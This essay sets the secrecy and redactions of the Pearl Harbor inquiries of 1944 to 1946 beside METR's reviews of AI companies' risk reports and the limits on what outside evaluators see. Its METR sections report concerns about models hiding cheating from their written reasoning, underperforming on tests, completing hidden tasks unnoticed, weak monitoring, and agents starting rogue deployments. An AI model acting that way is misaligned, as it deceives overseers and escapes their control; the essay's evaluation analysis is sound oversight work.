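In the same week that the Army Board finally got to question officers about Magic, Marshall tried to tell the secret to Dewey, a politician with no clearance. Marshall had learned that Dewey knew something about the broken codes and might use it against Roosevelt in the election campaign. He wrote to Dewey on 25 September 1944, and Clarke delivered the letter by hand the next day.

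Marshall asked Dewey to promise not to share the letter's contents. Dewey refused for two reasons, which Marshall set out in his second letter. William Friedman reprints that letter in *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* Dewey had noticed the word "cryptograph" and thought he already knew some of what the first letter would say, so promising silence about all of it would mean he could no longer discuss things he had learned elsewhere. He also did not believe that the head of the Army would write to a presidential candidate without the President's knowledge.

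Marshall answered each of Dewey's objections. On 27 September he offered a narrower condition, under which Dewey had to keep quiet only about facts he did not already know and did not later learn from someone else. He also gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor Stimson knew about the letters. The only people who did were Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, seven officers responsible for the security of military communications, and the secretary who typed the letters. Dewey was to return the letter to Clarke, and Marshall promised to keep it on file in case Dewey wanted to see it again.

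The new condition was fairer, but Marshall could not enforce it because he had no record of what Dewey knew beforehand. He relied on Dewey's honesty and the strength of his own reasons. Dewey kept the codes out of his campaign. Clausen's memoir says this decision "cost him the election," which seems very unlikely, since Roosevelt won 432 of the 531 electoral votes.

To persuade Dewey, Marshall had to tell him things the public did not know. He admitted that the government had withdrawn every reference to Magic from the Roberts Commission's report, so that parts of it "necessarily appeared incomplete." Readers in January 1942 had no way to tell that those gaps were deliberate. Marshall also cited the code that the Americans lost through the OSS search in Portugal, and complained that a recent speech by Congressman Harness could tip off the Japanese even though most Americans would miss the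 point. In both cases, people did or risked damage because they didn't know what they were endangering, which is a decent argument for telling a few more people, on conditions.

Marshall was less frank about Hawaii. He told Dewey that the decrypts had not mentioned Japan's intentions there until a last message, which the Americans read on 8 December. That may be defensible if "intentions" means an announced plan of attack. But the letter leaves out Tokyo's questions about ships in Pearl Harbor, some of which the codebreakers had read in October. Dewey was the only outsider Marshall trusted with the secret, but he had no way to check Marshall's summary, even though Marshall's own conduct was in question.

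### What an AI company's employee would need to see

Clausen needed both a clearance and a way to prove it to witnesses. Stimson's order released witnesses from their earlier instructions, and an officer who doubted it could ask his own chief, who had received it directly. The decrypts showed that Clausen already had the secret, so an honest answer would not give it away. Either one alone would have been weaker, because someone could forge a letter or steal the decrypts.

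But a witness who was shown the decrypts could see what the investigator had and fit his story to it. He might also come to think he remembered a document he had only just read. It would have been better to use the order first, record what the witness remembered unaided, and then show him the documents.

An employee of an AI company is in an easier position than Miles was. These companies are publicly known to test their models for dangerous abilities, so an employee can say "I'm not allowed to discuss that" without giving anything away. But Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticizing the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

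Suppose that an outside evaluator wants to interview someone who ran a company's biological weapons tests. The employee would reasonably want to see:

- A written release from someone who can bind the company, such as its general counsel. It should name the evaluator and the subjects covered, and should state that it overrides the employee's confidentiality agreement.
- A way to confirm the release without going through the evaluator, for example a notice from the legal department.
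- A list of the files the evaluator already has. Titles and dates would usually be enough, so nobody needs to carry hazardous transcripts around the way Clausen carried decrypts.
- A statement of who will read the interview notes. Clausen's affidavits went to the head of the Army's own department, and a colonel who was contradicting Marshall would have known that.

Even a release like this would not cover results that a government has classified.

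Without a release, the employee must rely on whistleblower law, which mostly covers reporting to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not outside evaluators. Developers of frontier models may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a violation of the Act or a catastrophic risk that poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

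Federal law has similar limits. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Neither offers much protection for disclosures to an evaluator who is not a lawyer or an official.

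The European Union comes a bit closer. Its AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of AI Act violations, and the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. An evaluator could probably receive protected reports only if it was appointed to run that channel, not if it was only there to test the model.

An evaluator would also want to hear about many things that aren't violations. An employee might think that the red teamers had too little time, or that the company picked a threshold its model was sure to stay under. These would be some of the most useful things to learn in an interview, but an employee relying only on a whistleblower law would take a real risk by raising them.

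## How secret findings reached the public, 1944 to 1946

In October 1944 the Army Board and the Navy Court criticized Washington largely on the basis of Magic decrypts. Japan was still using most of the codes, so each panel wrote two documents, a general report that the government might publish one day and a Top Secret one that discussed the decrypts.

The Navy Court acknowledged in its main report that it was withholding information. It stated that "certain other important information" had reached the War and Navy Departments before the attack and that nobody had passed it to Kimmel or Short. The court gave no details because it had heard that disclosing them would harm the war effort. Readers without clearance could see where information was missing and which finding depended on it, but not what the information was. The court's three admirals put the details in an addendum for Forrestal.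 They explained that the information came from broken diplomatic codes and described each message, usually with an exhibit number and a date, so Forrestal could check the messages behind the court's finding against Stark.

The Army Board's Top Secret report, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack printed in 1946, contains judgments as well as evidence. The generals wrote that the story of Washington's warning to Short on 27 November 1941 "takes on a whole new aspect when the facts are really known." Anyone who had only the general report lacked much of the Board's case against the War Department.

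The Board also had to decide whether some of its evidence was still secret. Safford testified that Japan no longer used the code in the "winds" messages, so there was no reason not to discuss them openly. Bratton thought that revealing the interception might cause Japan to change more codes. The Board chose "the safe plan" and classified everything about the messages. That was reasonable for three generals who were not codebreakers, but a panel in their position will nearly always choose secrecy, because it takes the blame for a leak and gains little from openness.

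### What Admiral King wanted to withhold

Forrestal asked Admiral King how much of the Navy Court's record had to stay secret. King replied in a memorandum of 3 November 1944, reprinted in the U.S. Congress's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*. His main reason for secrecy was the one Marshall had given Dewey, that Japan might change its codes if it learned the Americans could read them. He also wanted to protect American codes. Japan had presumably recorded the Navy's coded messages, and publishing the exact English text would help it break the codes.

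King attached a list of the material he wanted to withhold. It included the whole Top Secret volume, 55 paragraphs and one full page from the other four volumes, all the Top Secret exhibits, and 18 other exhibits. He also wanted to cut parts of the court's findings and opinions, including every passage that criticized Stark and two opinions in Kimmel's favor. One of the passages about Stark was only a statement that he had important information and failed to send it to Kimmel. It did not include the source or describe any message, so it is hard to see what Japan could have learned from it. King would have kept the court's final opinion, that nobody in the Navy had committed an offense or incurred serious blame.

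King does not seem to have been protecting Stark, since three days later he wrote a secret review of the court's report in which he agreed that Stark had failed to keep Kimmel properly informed. He advised Forrestal not to publish the shortened report because he expected it to look "disjointed and full of unexplained gaps." He thought Congress and the press would then suspect a whitewash and demand more, and the argument might expose the secret. He also doubted that Kimmel's civilian lawyers, who knew about the decrypts, would stay quiet if the Navy published the evidence against their client while suppressing his main defense.

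King preferred to publish nothing. If the two secretaries had to announce something, he suggested they tell the public, in three sentences, that nobody deserved a court-martial and that the record would stay closed until the war ended.

Stimson and Forrestal were somewhat more open in the short statements they issued on 1 December 1944. In his statement, which Clausen reprinted in his own report, Stimson acknowledged that the Army Board had found fault with officers in the War Department as well as in the field. He agreed with only some of the Board's conclusions and singled out only Short. Forrestal announced that he had found errors at Pearl Harbor and in Washington but did not name the officers, though he named Kimmel and Stark in a secret document of the same date.

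Neither man told the public that the Navy Court had cleared Kimmel. This silence hurt Kimmel more than it hurt anyone in Washington, because the Roberts Commission's report, which blamed him, had been public for nearly three years. The timing also suited the administration, because the presidential election was over by then. King's reasons for secrecy were still good, though, because the war with Japan would last more than eight more months.

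### One paragraph in two versions

In 1945 the Navy prepared public versions of two endorsements, the formal comments that reviewing officials attach to a report. They were King's secret endorsement of November 1944 and Forrestal's final endorsement, which also took into account Admiral Hewitt's new evidence. A member of Forrestal's staff noted in the file that the Navy had paraphrased King's endorsement "by the deletion of the magic." The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack later printed the secret and public texts together, so readers can compare them.

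One paragraph of Forrestal's endorsement is about American spying on the Japanese consulate in Honolulu. He approved Hewitt's conclusions 12 and 13 in the secret text but kept only the substance of conclusion 12 in the public text.

| Subject | Secret text | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone taps and cables that the Americans obtained in Honolulu | They revealed nothing before 7 December to suggest that an attack was likely | The same |
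| Laws that denied access to the consulate's cables | "A definite handicap" to intelligence work in Hawaii | The same |
| Consulate messages about the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor | The Army and Navy had decrypted them, but the Navy Department did not send them to Kimmel | No mention |
| Other intercepted messages that pointed to an attack on Pearl Harbor | The Army did not decrypt them in time, apparently because it had too few people | No mention |

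Everything in the public paragraph is also in the secret one, but the public one omits that Washington had some of the consulate's messages about ships and kept them from Kimmel, and that the Army was too short of staff to read others. These omissions shifted blame from the two departments to the law. A reader of the public text would think that spying on the consulate had produced no useful warning, partly because of the law.

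The rest of the public endorsement partly corrects that impression. About two pages later, Forrestal agreed that Stark had failed to tell Kimmel about "certain information" showing Japan's interest in the ships at Pearl Harbor. A careful reader could connect the two passages. The Army's shortage of codebreakers doesn't appear in the public text.

A reader could tell in general that something was missing, but not where. Near the start, Forrestal wrote that he had avoided any reference that would disclose secret sources, which he described as "many," including the OSS and the FBI. He did not mention codebreaking, and nothing in the paragraph about the consulate shows that he had cut half of it. The Navy removed Hewitt's numbers, so nobody could notice that 13 was missing after 12, and it renumbered Forrestal's own paragraphs, which fell from nineteen to fifteen. King had worried about unexplained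 gaps, and the Navy dealt with them by hiding them. Marking each cut where it fell would have been more honest, and the same is true when an AI company shortens an outside reviewer's report.

Forrestal's verdict on Admirals Kimmel and Stark was almost word for word the same in the secret and public texts, but the balance of the evidence changed. He concluded that both men had failed to show the "superior judgment" their commands required, and he barred them from any post that needed it. In the secret text he listed what the Navy Department had known. By 1 December, for example, it knew that Japan intended to strike without warning, and by nine in the evening of 6 December it had thirteen parts of the final message. In the public text he wrote only that there was "ample evidence" of a coming surprise move.

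The evidence against Kimmel stayed in the published version, including his conversation with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, on 2 December 1941. When Layton admitted that he did not know where four Japanese carriers were, Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu, without Layton knowing. The Navy could publish this because Layton's estimates came from studying who was transmitting by radio, which it considered less sensitive than reading the messages. The evidence of Washington's failures came mostly from Magic. Hiding Magic was therefore bound to make the published case against Stark look weaker than the case against Kimmel, whether or not anyone at the Navy Department intended this.

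The winds passage in King's endorsement was wrong in the opposite direction. In November 1941 Tokyo had told its diplomats to listen for certain phrases in the weather forecasts of its news broadcasts. "East wind rain" would mean that relations with the United States were in danger, and "north wind cloudy" would mean the same for Russia. King wrote in the secret version that American monitors had twice heard the signal for Russia. He added that Safford remembered seeing a yellow slip with a signal for the United States and Britain, but that no written record of it could be found.

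The public version mentions neither Russia nor Safford's slip. It states that the monitors heard "the expected broadcast" twice and that nobody sent it to Kimmel. Most readers would conclude that Washington had received a signal of war with the United States and kept it from him, so hiding the details made Washington look worse. The Navy attached a footnote that contradicts the statement about the monitors, explaining that later investigations indicated the Navy had never received the vital broadcasts.

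Some of the changes to Forrestal's endorsement had nothing to do with codes. The original called Kimmel's not searching the sea with aircraft his "most grievous failure," while the public text called it his "most serious omission." The public text also left out a recommendation by the Navy's chief legal officer, which King supported, that Kimmel should get a court-martial if he insisted on one. It may have been left out because both men made it in their comments on Hewitt's report, which was still secret. Publishing it would have shown the public that senior officers thought Kimmel had a moral right to defend himself.

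### Truman's orders and the open hearings

President Truman released the Army and Navy reports on 29 August 1945, two weeks after Japan agreed to surrender. The release included the Navy Court's findings, the endorsements and the Army Board's general report (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1945). When a reporter asked why he was releasing them now, Truman replied that there was "nothing there that needs to be covered up now that hostilities have ceased" (Truman Library transcript, 1945).

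The day before, Truman had ordered the government to prevent the release of information about American codebreaking. The order covered methods, past successes and specific results, and only he could make exceptions. He may have meant only that the papers in front of the reporters contained nothing to hide. But the Navy had already removed material from those papers, and under his order nobody in the government could explain publicly what it was.

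King's forecast of the reaction was accurate. Time reported that the release ran to 130,000 words and that congressmen were calling it a whitewash before they had finished reading it. The gaps are very unlikely to have caused that first reaction, because the critics had not read far enough to find them. The Senate voted for a new investigation on 6 September, and the House followed five days later.

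The new joint committee had six Democrats and four Republicans. Congress gave it the power to subpoena witnesses and papers and prohibited the use of military witnesses' testimony against them in court. But Truman's August order barred officers from discussing Magic in an open hearing. On 23 October he made an exception for the committee. He told the State, War and Navy Departments to hand over any relevant information and let their people testify in public, and the committee could decide how to use what it received.

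The open hearings began on 15 November. According to its report, the U.S. Congress committee sat for 70 days, heard 43 witnesses and took about 15,000 pages of testimony. It also printed the records of the earlier inquiries, including their secret volumes, which brought the whole record to roughly ten million words.

The committee's Republican members thought they were still not seeing enough evidence. Senators Homer Ferguson and Owen Brewster, who wrote the minority report, objected to the limits in Truman's orders. The October exception named only three departments. In November he allowed other government employees to come forward and tell members what they knew, but only orally, and the permission did not cover files. The Republicans also complained that documents reached them too late to prepare for witnesses. The Democratic majority would not let individual members search the files and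 left that work to counsel who served the whole committee.

The Republicans had a fair point about the arrangements for private papers. Grace Tully, who had custody of Roosevelt's files, decided which might be relevant and sent those. Stimson supplied the parts of his diary that counsel asked for and assured the committee that nothing else in it concerned Pearl Harbor. Joseph Grew, the former ambassador to Japan, gave a similar assurance about his own diary, and the committee did not ask for the rest.

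The majority also refused one member's request to call Winston Churchill, then a guest in the United States. It turned down a request for State Department papers about Tyler Kent, a clerk at the American embassy in London whom a British court had convicted of taking secret documents. The State Department had advised that the papers were irrelevant, and Kent told members he knew nothing bearing on the attack.

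None of this shows that anyone hid an important document. Tully was willing to testify about her search, and Stimson answered written questions under oath. Still, the committee had subpoena power and chose instead to accept the word of a former cabinet member whose conduct it was investigating. By 1946, getting clearance to see secret evidence was largely no longer a problem, but who held that evidence still was.

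### What publication settled

Anyone could now answer the main factual questions about Magic from the open record. They could read the messages, see when the codebreakers had translated them and follow the testimony about who had received them. They could also see that the Navy Court had based its criticism of Stark on actual decrypts, a fact they previously had to take on trust.

The members still disagreed about blame. The majority put more of it on Hawaii than Ferguson and Brewster did. Congressman Frank Keefe signed the majority report but added a statement complaining that it was too easy on Washington. A staff member at the Central Intelligence Group, summarizing the dispute in August 1946, thought that neither Keefe nor the minority had materially changed the majority's account of the intelligence. That seems broadly right, although the writer worked for an intelligence agency. The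 members argued mostly about who should have acted on the messages, and less about what the messages were.

The winds message was an exception. The Navy Court had accepted in its secret addendum that the Navy received the message on 4 December. Hewitt concluded that no message using the code words for the United States had arrived before the attack. The congressional committee set out the evidence on both sides in a long appendix and agreed with Hewitt, but Safford still believed that he had seen the message. Publishing all the testimony could not settle the dispute because nobody could find a copy.

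Publication also had a drawback. Testimony on 4 December 1945 revealed that American and British codebreakers had worked together before the two countries were official allies. The United States Communications Intelligence Board, which supervised American codebreaking, was still discussing the disclosure almost nine years later in *Revelation of Cryptanalytic Cooperation Between the U.S. and the U.K* (1954). After making public more codebreaking secrets than any earlier inquiry, the joint committee recommended that Congress study a law to protect classified material more fully.

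### Did secrecy feed the conspiracy theories?

Secrecy arguably helped spread the best-known conspiracy theory, that Roosevelt knew the attack was coming and let it happen. The government removed references to Magic from the Roberts report before publishing it in 1942, then kept the 1944 reports secret. When the public could finally read those reports, it learned that they had found fault in Washington, contradicting the Roberts report. People who had suspected a cover-up were right that officials had hidden something important, even if they were wrong about what it was.

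Secrecy also allowed people to make claims that were almost impossible to check. Morgenstern, the anti-Roosevelt journalist, wrote in 1947 that Army intelligence had carried out an inquiry for Roosevelt that was so secret its existence was known "only by hearsay." Such a claim sounds more plausible after a government has admitted to other secrets.

But Morgenstern's book came out after the hearings and drew heavily on them, so the open record did not stop the theory and gave its supporters much new material. The Army Board's Top Secret report had said that by the morning of 7 December "everything that the Japanese were planning to do was known" except for the final message. This was a serious exaggeration, but once Congress had printed it, a writer could quote three generals as saying that Washington knew. Safford's testimony was just as useful to the theory's supporters. He had told the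 Board that the Navy's file for December 1941 was complete except for number 7001, which he thought was probably the missing winds message.

Johnson thought that both Pearl Harbor and changes in the political climate had shaped the public's view of codebreaking. Many who believed the worst of Roosevelt had opposed him long before the attack, and more documents were unlikely to change their minds.

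The theories continued for decades, in books such as John Toland's *Infamy* (1982) and Robert Stinnett's *Day of Deceit* (1999). Stinnett relied less on the diplomatic messages Congress had published than on the Japanese navy's radio traffic, and claimed the Americans had read enough of it to follow the carriers. Those naval intercepts had stayed secret long after 1946. Secrecy probably affected which theory people believed more than whether they believed one. After 1946, arguments about the diplomatic messages were easier to check, and the more ambitious claims shifted to records that were still closed.

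## What AI companies show outside evaluators

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic marked each place where it had removed text, whereas readers of Forrestal's public endorsement in 1945 could not tell where the Navy had cut it. METR, which had read Anthropic's full report, told the public what kind of material was missing and whether any of it mattered.

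An outside evaluator can only do its job if the company shows it enough. Its access can range from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the company's offices.

### From a customer account to a staff interview

Anyone can test a released model by sending it prompts and reading the answers. An evaluator who gets a dangerous answer this way shows that the company's filters failed. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns little about what it could do without the filters, a question that other kinds of access help answer.

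| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | What customers can get from it with the filters on | What it could do without them |
| Internal models, including versions with fewer safeguards | What the company's staff, or a thief, could get from a model before its release | How the company trained the model and how it supervises it |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote about cheating, or about being in a test, while it worked | Any plan it did not write down |
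| Unredacted reports and internal data | Whether the public version is a fair summary | Whether the company's records are complete and correct |
| Staff interviews | Whether the company's written answers match what its employees know | Whether employees feel free to talk, and whether the evaluator met the right ones |

Raw reasoning is the text a model writes while it works through a problem, before it answers. Customers may see only a summary. The raw text can reveal a lot, but an evaluator also needs to know how the company trained the model. If training penalized the model for writing about cheating, the model may have learned to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not penalized the model in this way while preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked whether any training had quietly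 reduced an ability it was worried about, since a low test score would then mean little.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading an audit as a whole. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, examines particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, auditors check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. No published review of an AI company comes close to AAL-4. METR's reviews are probably near the bottom of the scale, because METR often could not independently check what a company told it.

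### What METR learned by asking questions

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its risk report that included the passages it planned to cut. It also gave the team a draft review by its internal stress-testing team, the internal evidence behind its earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds, and samples from its alignment tests. These tests look for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

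METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgment would depend on. Anthropic completed it, but METR could publish only the questions.

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When it investigated further at METR's request, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report. The unredacted draft alone would not have revealed this, because Anthropic itself seems to have been mistaken about its training. In response to another request, Anthropic estimated how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, but METR could not verify the estimates directly.

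METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Such interviews avoid the main weakness of Clausen's, in which witnesses had often read the evidence first. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. But METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist, but one account is weak evidence about a whole company.

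Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Some answers led METR to drop an objection. METR left these objections in the review with the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence," so readers can see where it relied on private answers. For example, it had criticized Anthropic for not explaining why the new model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. METR withdrew the criticism after Anthropic explained the change privately, but readers still don't know the explanation.

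Anthropic privately told METR about flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden task without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

A survey of 16 Anthropic employees is the clearest example of what access can add. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the scores no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey to argue that the model could not automate research and development. Anthropic asked the employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none of the 16 thought the model met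 the threshold.

The public already knew that five of the sixteen employees surveyed had first given other answers and changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) drew on the full questionnaire and found further problems. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%," so a person who put the chance at 45% counted as evidence that the risk was low. Employees learned from the questionnaire's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a company risk threshold. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so a correct summary would have reported fifteen negative answers and one missing answer.

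METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found limits to what the model could do, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. But in the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Without the questionnaire, an outsider would have found it much harder to separate the conclusion, which was probably right, from the poor argument for it.

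METR published two versions each of its March and May reviews. The first assessed Anthropic's report as METR originally received it, and the second accounted for changes Anthropic had since made or planned to make in response. METR (2026) recommended the first version of the March review and gave the same advice in May. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a company that fixes its report after private criticism gets a milder public review. The second version of the March review left out two significant objections and six minor ones that were in the first.

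### What a redaction statement tells readers

A redaction statement is an evaluator's public account of what a company has removed and whether the hidden material would change the conclusion. In its first review METR considered four things:

- What kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much of it.
- Whether Anthropic's stated reasons were true.
- Whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in seeing the passage.
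- Whether any of it affected METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic (2025) said it cut text from that report that would have increased the risk of misuse or was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." METR agreed that the cuts fitted these categories and struck a reasonable balance. But it identified one group of cuts that mattered to its assessment, the details showing how far Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1, and recommended that Anthropic summarize them. The final public version stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, and added some detail on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

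In the March review, METR checked the reason Anthropic gave for each of five redactions. Anthropic had labeled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR thought one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth was labeled "public safety reasons," and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's own security. METR judged that publishing the redacted passages would not have added much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

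These are small corrections, but they would have been useful in 1944. An outside reader with access to the full record could have pointed out that Admiral King proposed cutting more than was necessary to protect the codes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on the internal version of the company's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

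Jurkovic and colleagues could publish their criticism of the monitoring without describing the examples. Without that criticism, readers of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find out. Anthropic could have redacted the criticism or vetoed the whole review, but it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during the company's publication review.

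A redaction statement is much less useful when most of the evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

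The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private evidence in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below 1.97.

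Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace. Readers cannot see much of the evidence for this estimate, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Anthropic defended withholding the details by saying they could help other developers go faster. That is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since a faster race could be dangerous for everyone. But a company would also want to hide such details for profit, and the public cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

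The statement also depends on the evaluator's view of what is important. When METR writes that a hidden passage does not affect its conclusion, a reader who weighs risks differently might disagree after seeing it. A second evaluator with the same access would be a useful check.

### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

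Four AI companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the companies' research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and METR used the approved facts in a public report on all four.

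METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to stop. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But the companies had no right to approve the report, so METR had more independence than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports that spring, when Anthropic could veto publication.

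The companies still had some influence over the conclusions because they controlled the facts. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the hidden information highly relevant, and it admitted this was subjective. It left out some interesting supporting details without telling readers where.

The companies could also withdraw silently until they approved the release of their information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. A company with worrying results had the most reason to withdraw, so the public report might have covered only the companies with better results. There is no evidence that this happened, and METR was right to disclose that it could have.

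METR also disclosed that needing companies to keep cooperating made it less willing to object to redactions. It said it sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend because a government or a customer would want to know if one company was much less careful than the rest.

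### Evaluators in the company's offices

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

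Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

An evaluator who can look for evidence independently has a big advantage over one who sees only what others send. Clausen worked mainly from messages that the Army Board had already seen. A METR employee with access to the company's internal tools may find a document that nobody thought to send.

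Access for the November assessment was narrower in at least one way. Brinsa writes that from 12 August to 29 October METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers. It did not ask for or receive the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR still got more access than it had expected.

The same private material allowed METR to question one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

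### Could METR afford to disagree?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic announced the new access, answers its own question with an unqualified no. It argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

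METR says the developers it has worked with have also provided access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Under Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Free access to models is far less than a salary, but losing it would make an evaluator's work much harder.

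Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but METR is still a limited check. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, corrected its survey and reported that its monitoring looked worse from the inside. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May criticism, which is a good sign, although METR had agreed with the company's overall conclusion in every review up to then. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR decided that a valuable model was too dangerous to use. A company might then find reasons to redact more or to invite a different evaluator next time.

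Deadlines are a more ordinary problem. METR received the revised Opus 4.6 report on 3 March 2026 and submitted its updated review to Anthropic the next day. It had already spent about two weeks on the earlier version, but it had little time to test anything new. The October review was, by its own description, "relatively lightweight." The Army Board also got its most important evidence in its last week, and then overstated what some of the decrypts showed.

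The timing of these reviews also limited what they could prevent. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks before the March review came out. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use without a major incident. An evaluator judging a model before its release will not have that evidence.

### What the rules require

Anthropic could end most of these arrangements without breaking a law. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

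A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both, if these are available. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings.

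These commitments cover roughly the first three rows of the table above. The Code is much less specific about letting evaluators read internal reports or interview staff. Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires disclosure but does not require a company to give outside evaluators access. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also state how far outside evaluators took part in the assessment, and it may lawfully report that none did.

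SB 53 has a useful rule about redactions. A company may remove information from a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This description resembles METR's redaction statements, except that the company writes it. Nobody outside the company has to confirm that the description is fair or that restoring the missing passage would leave the conclusion unchanged.

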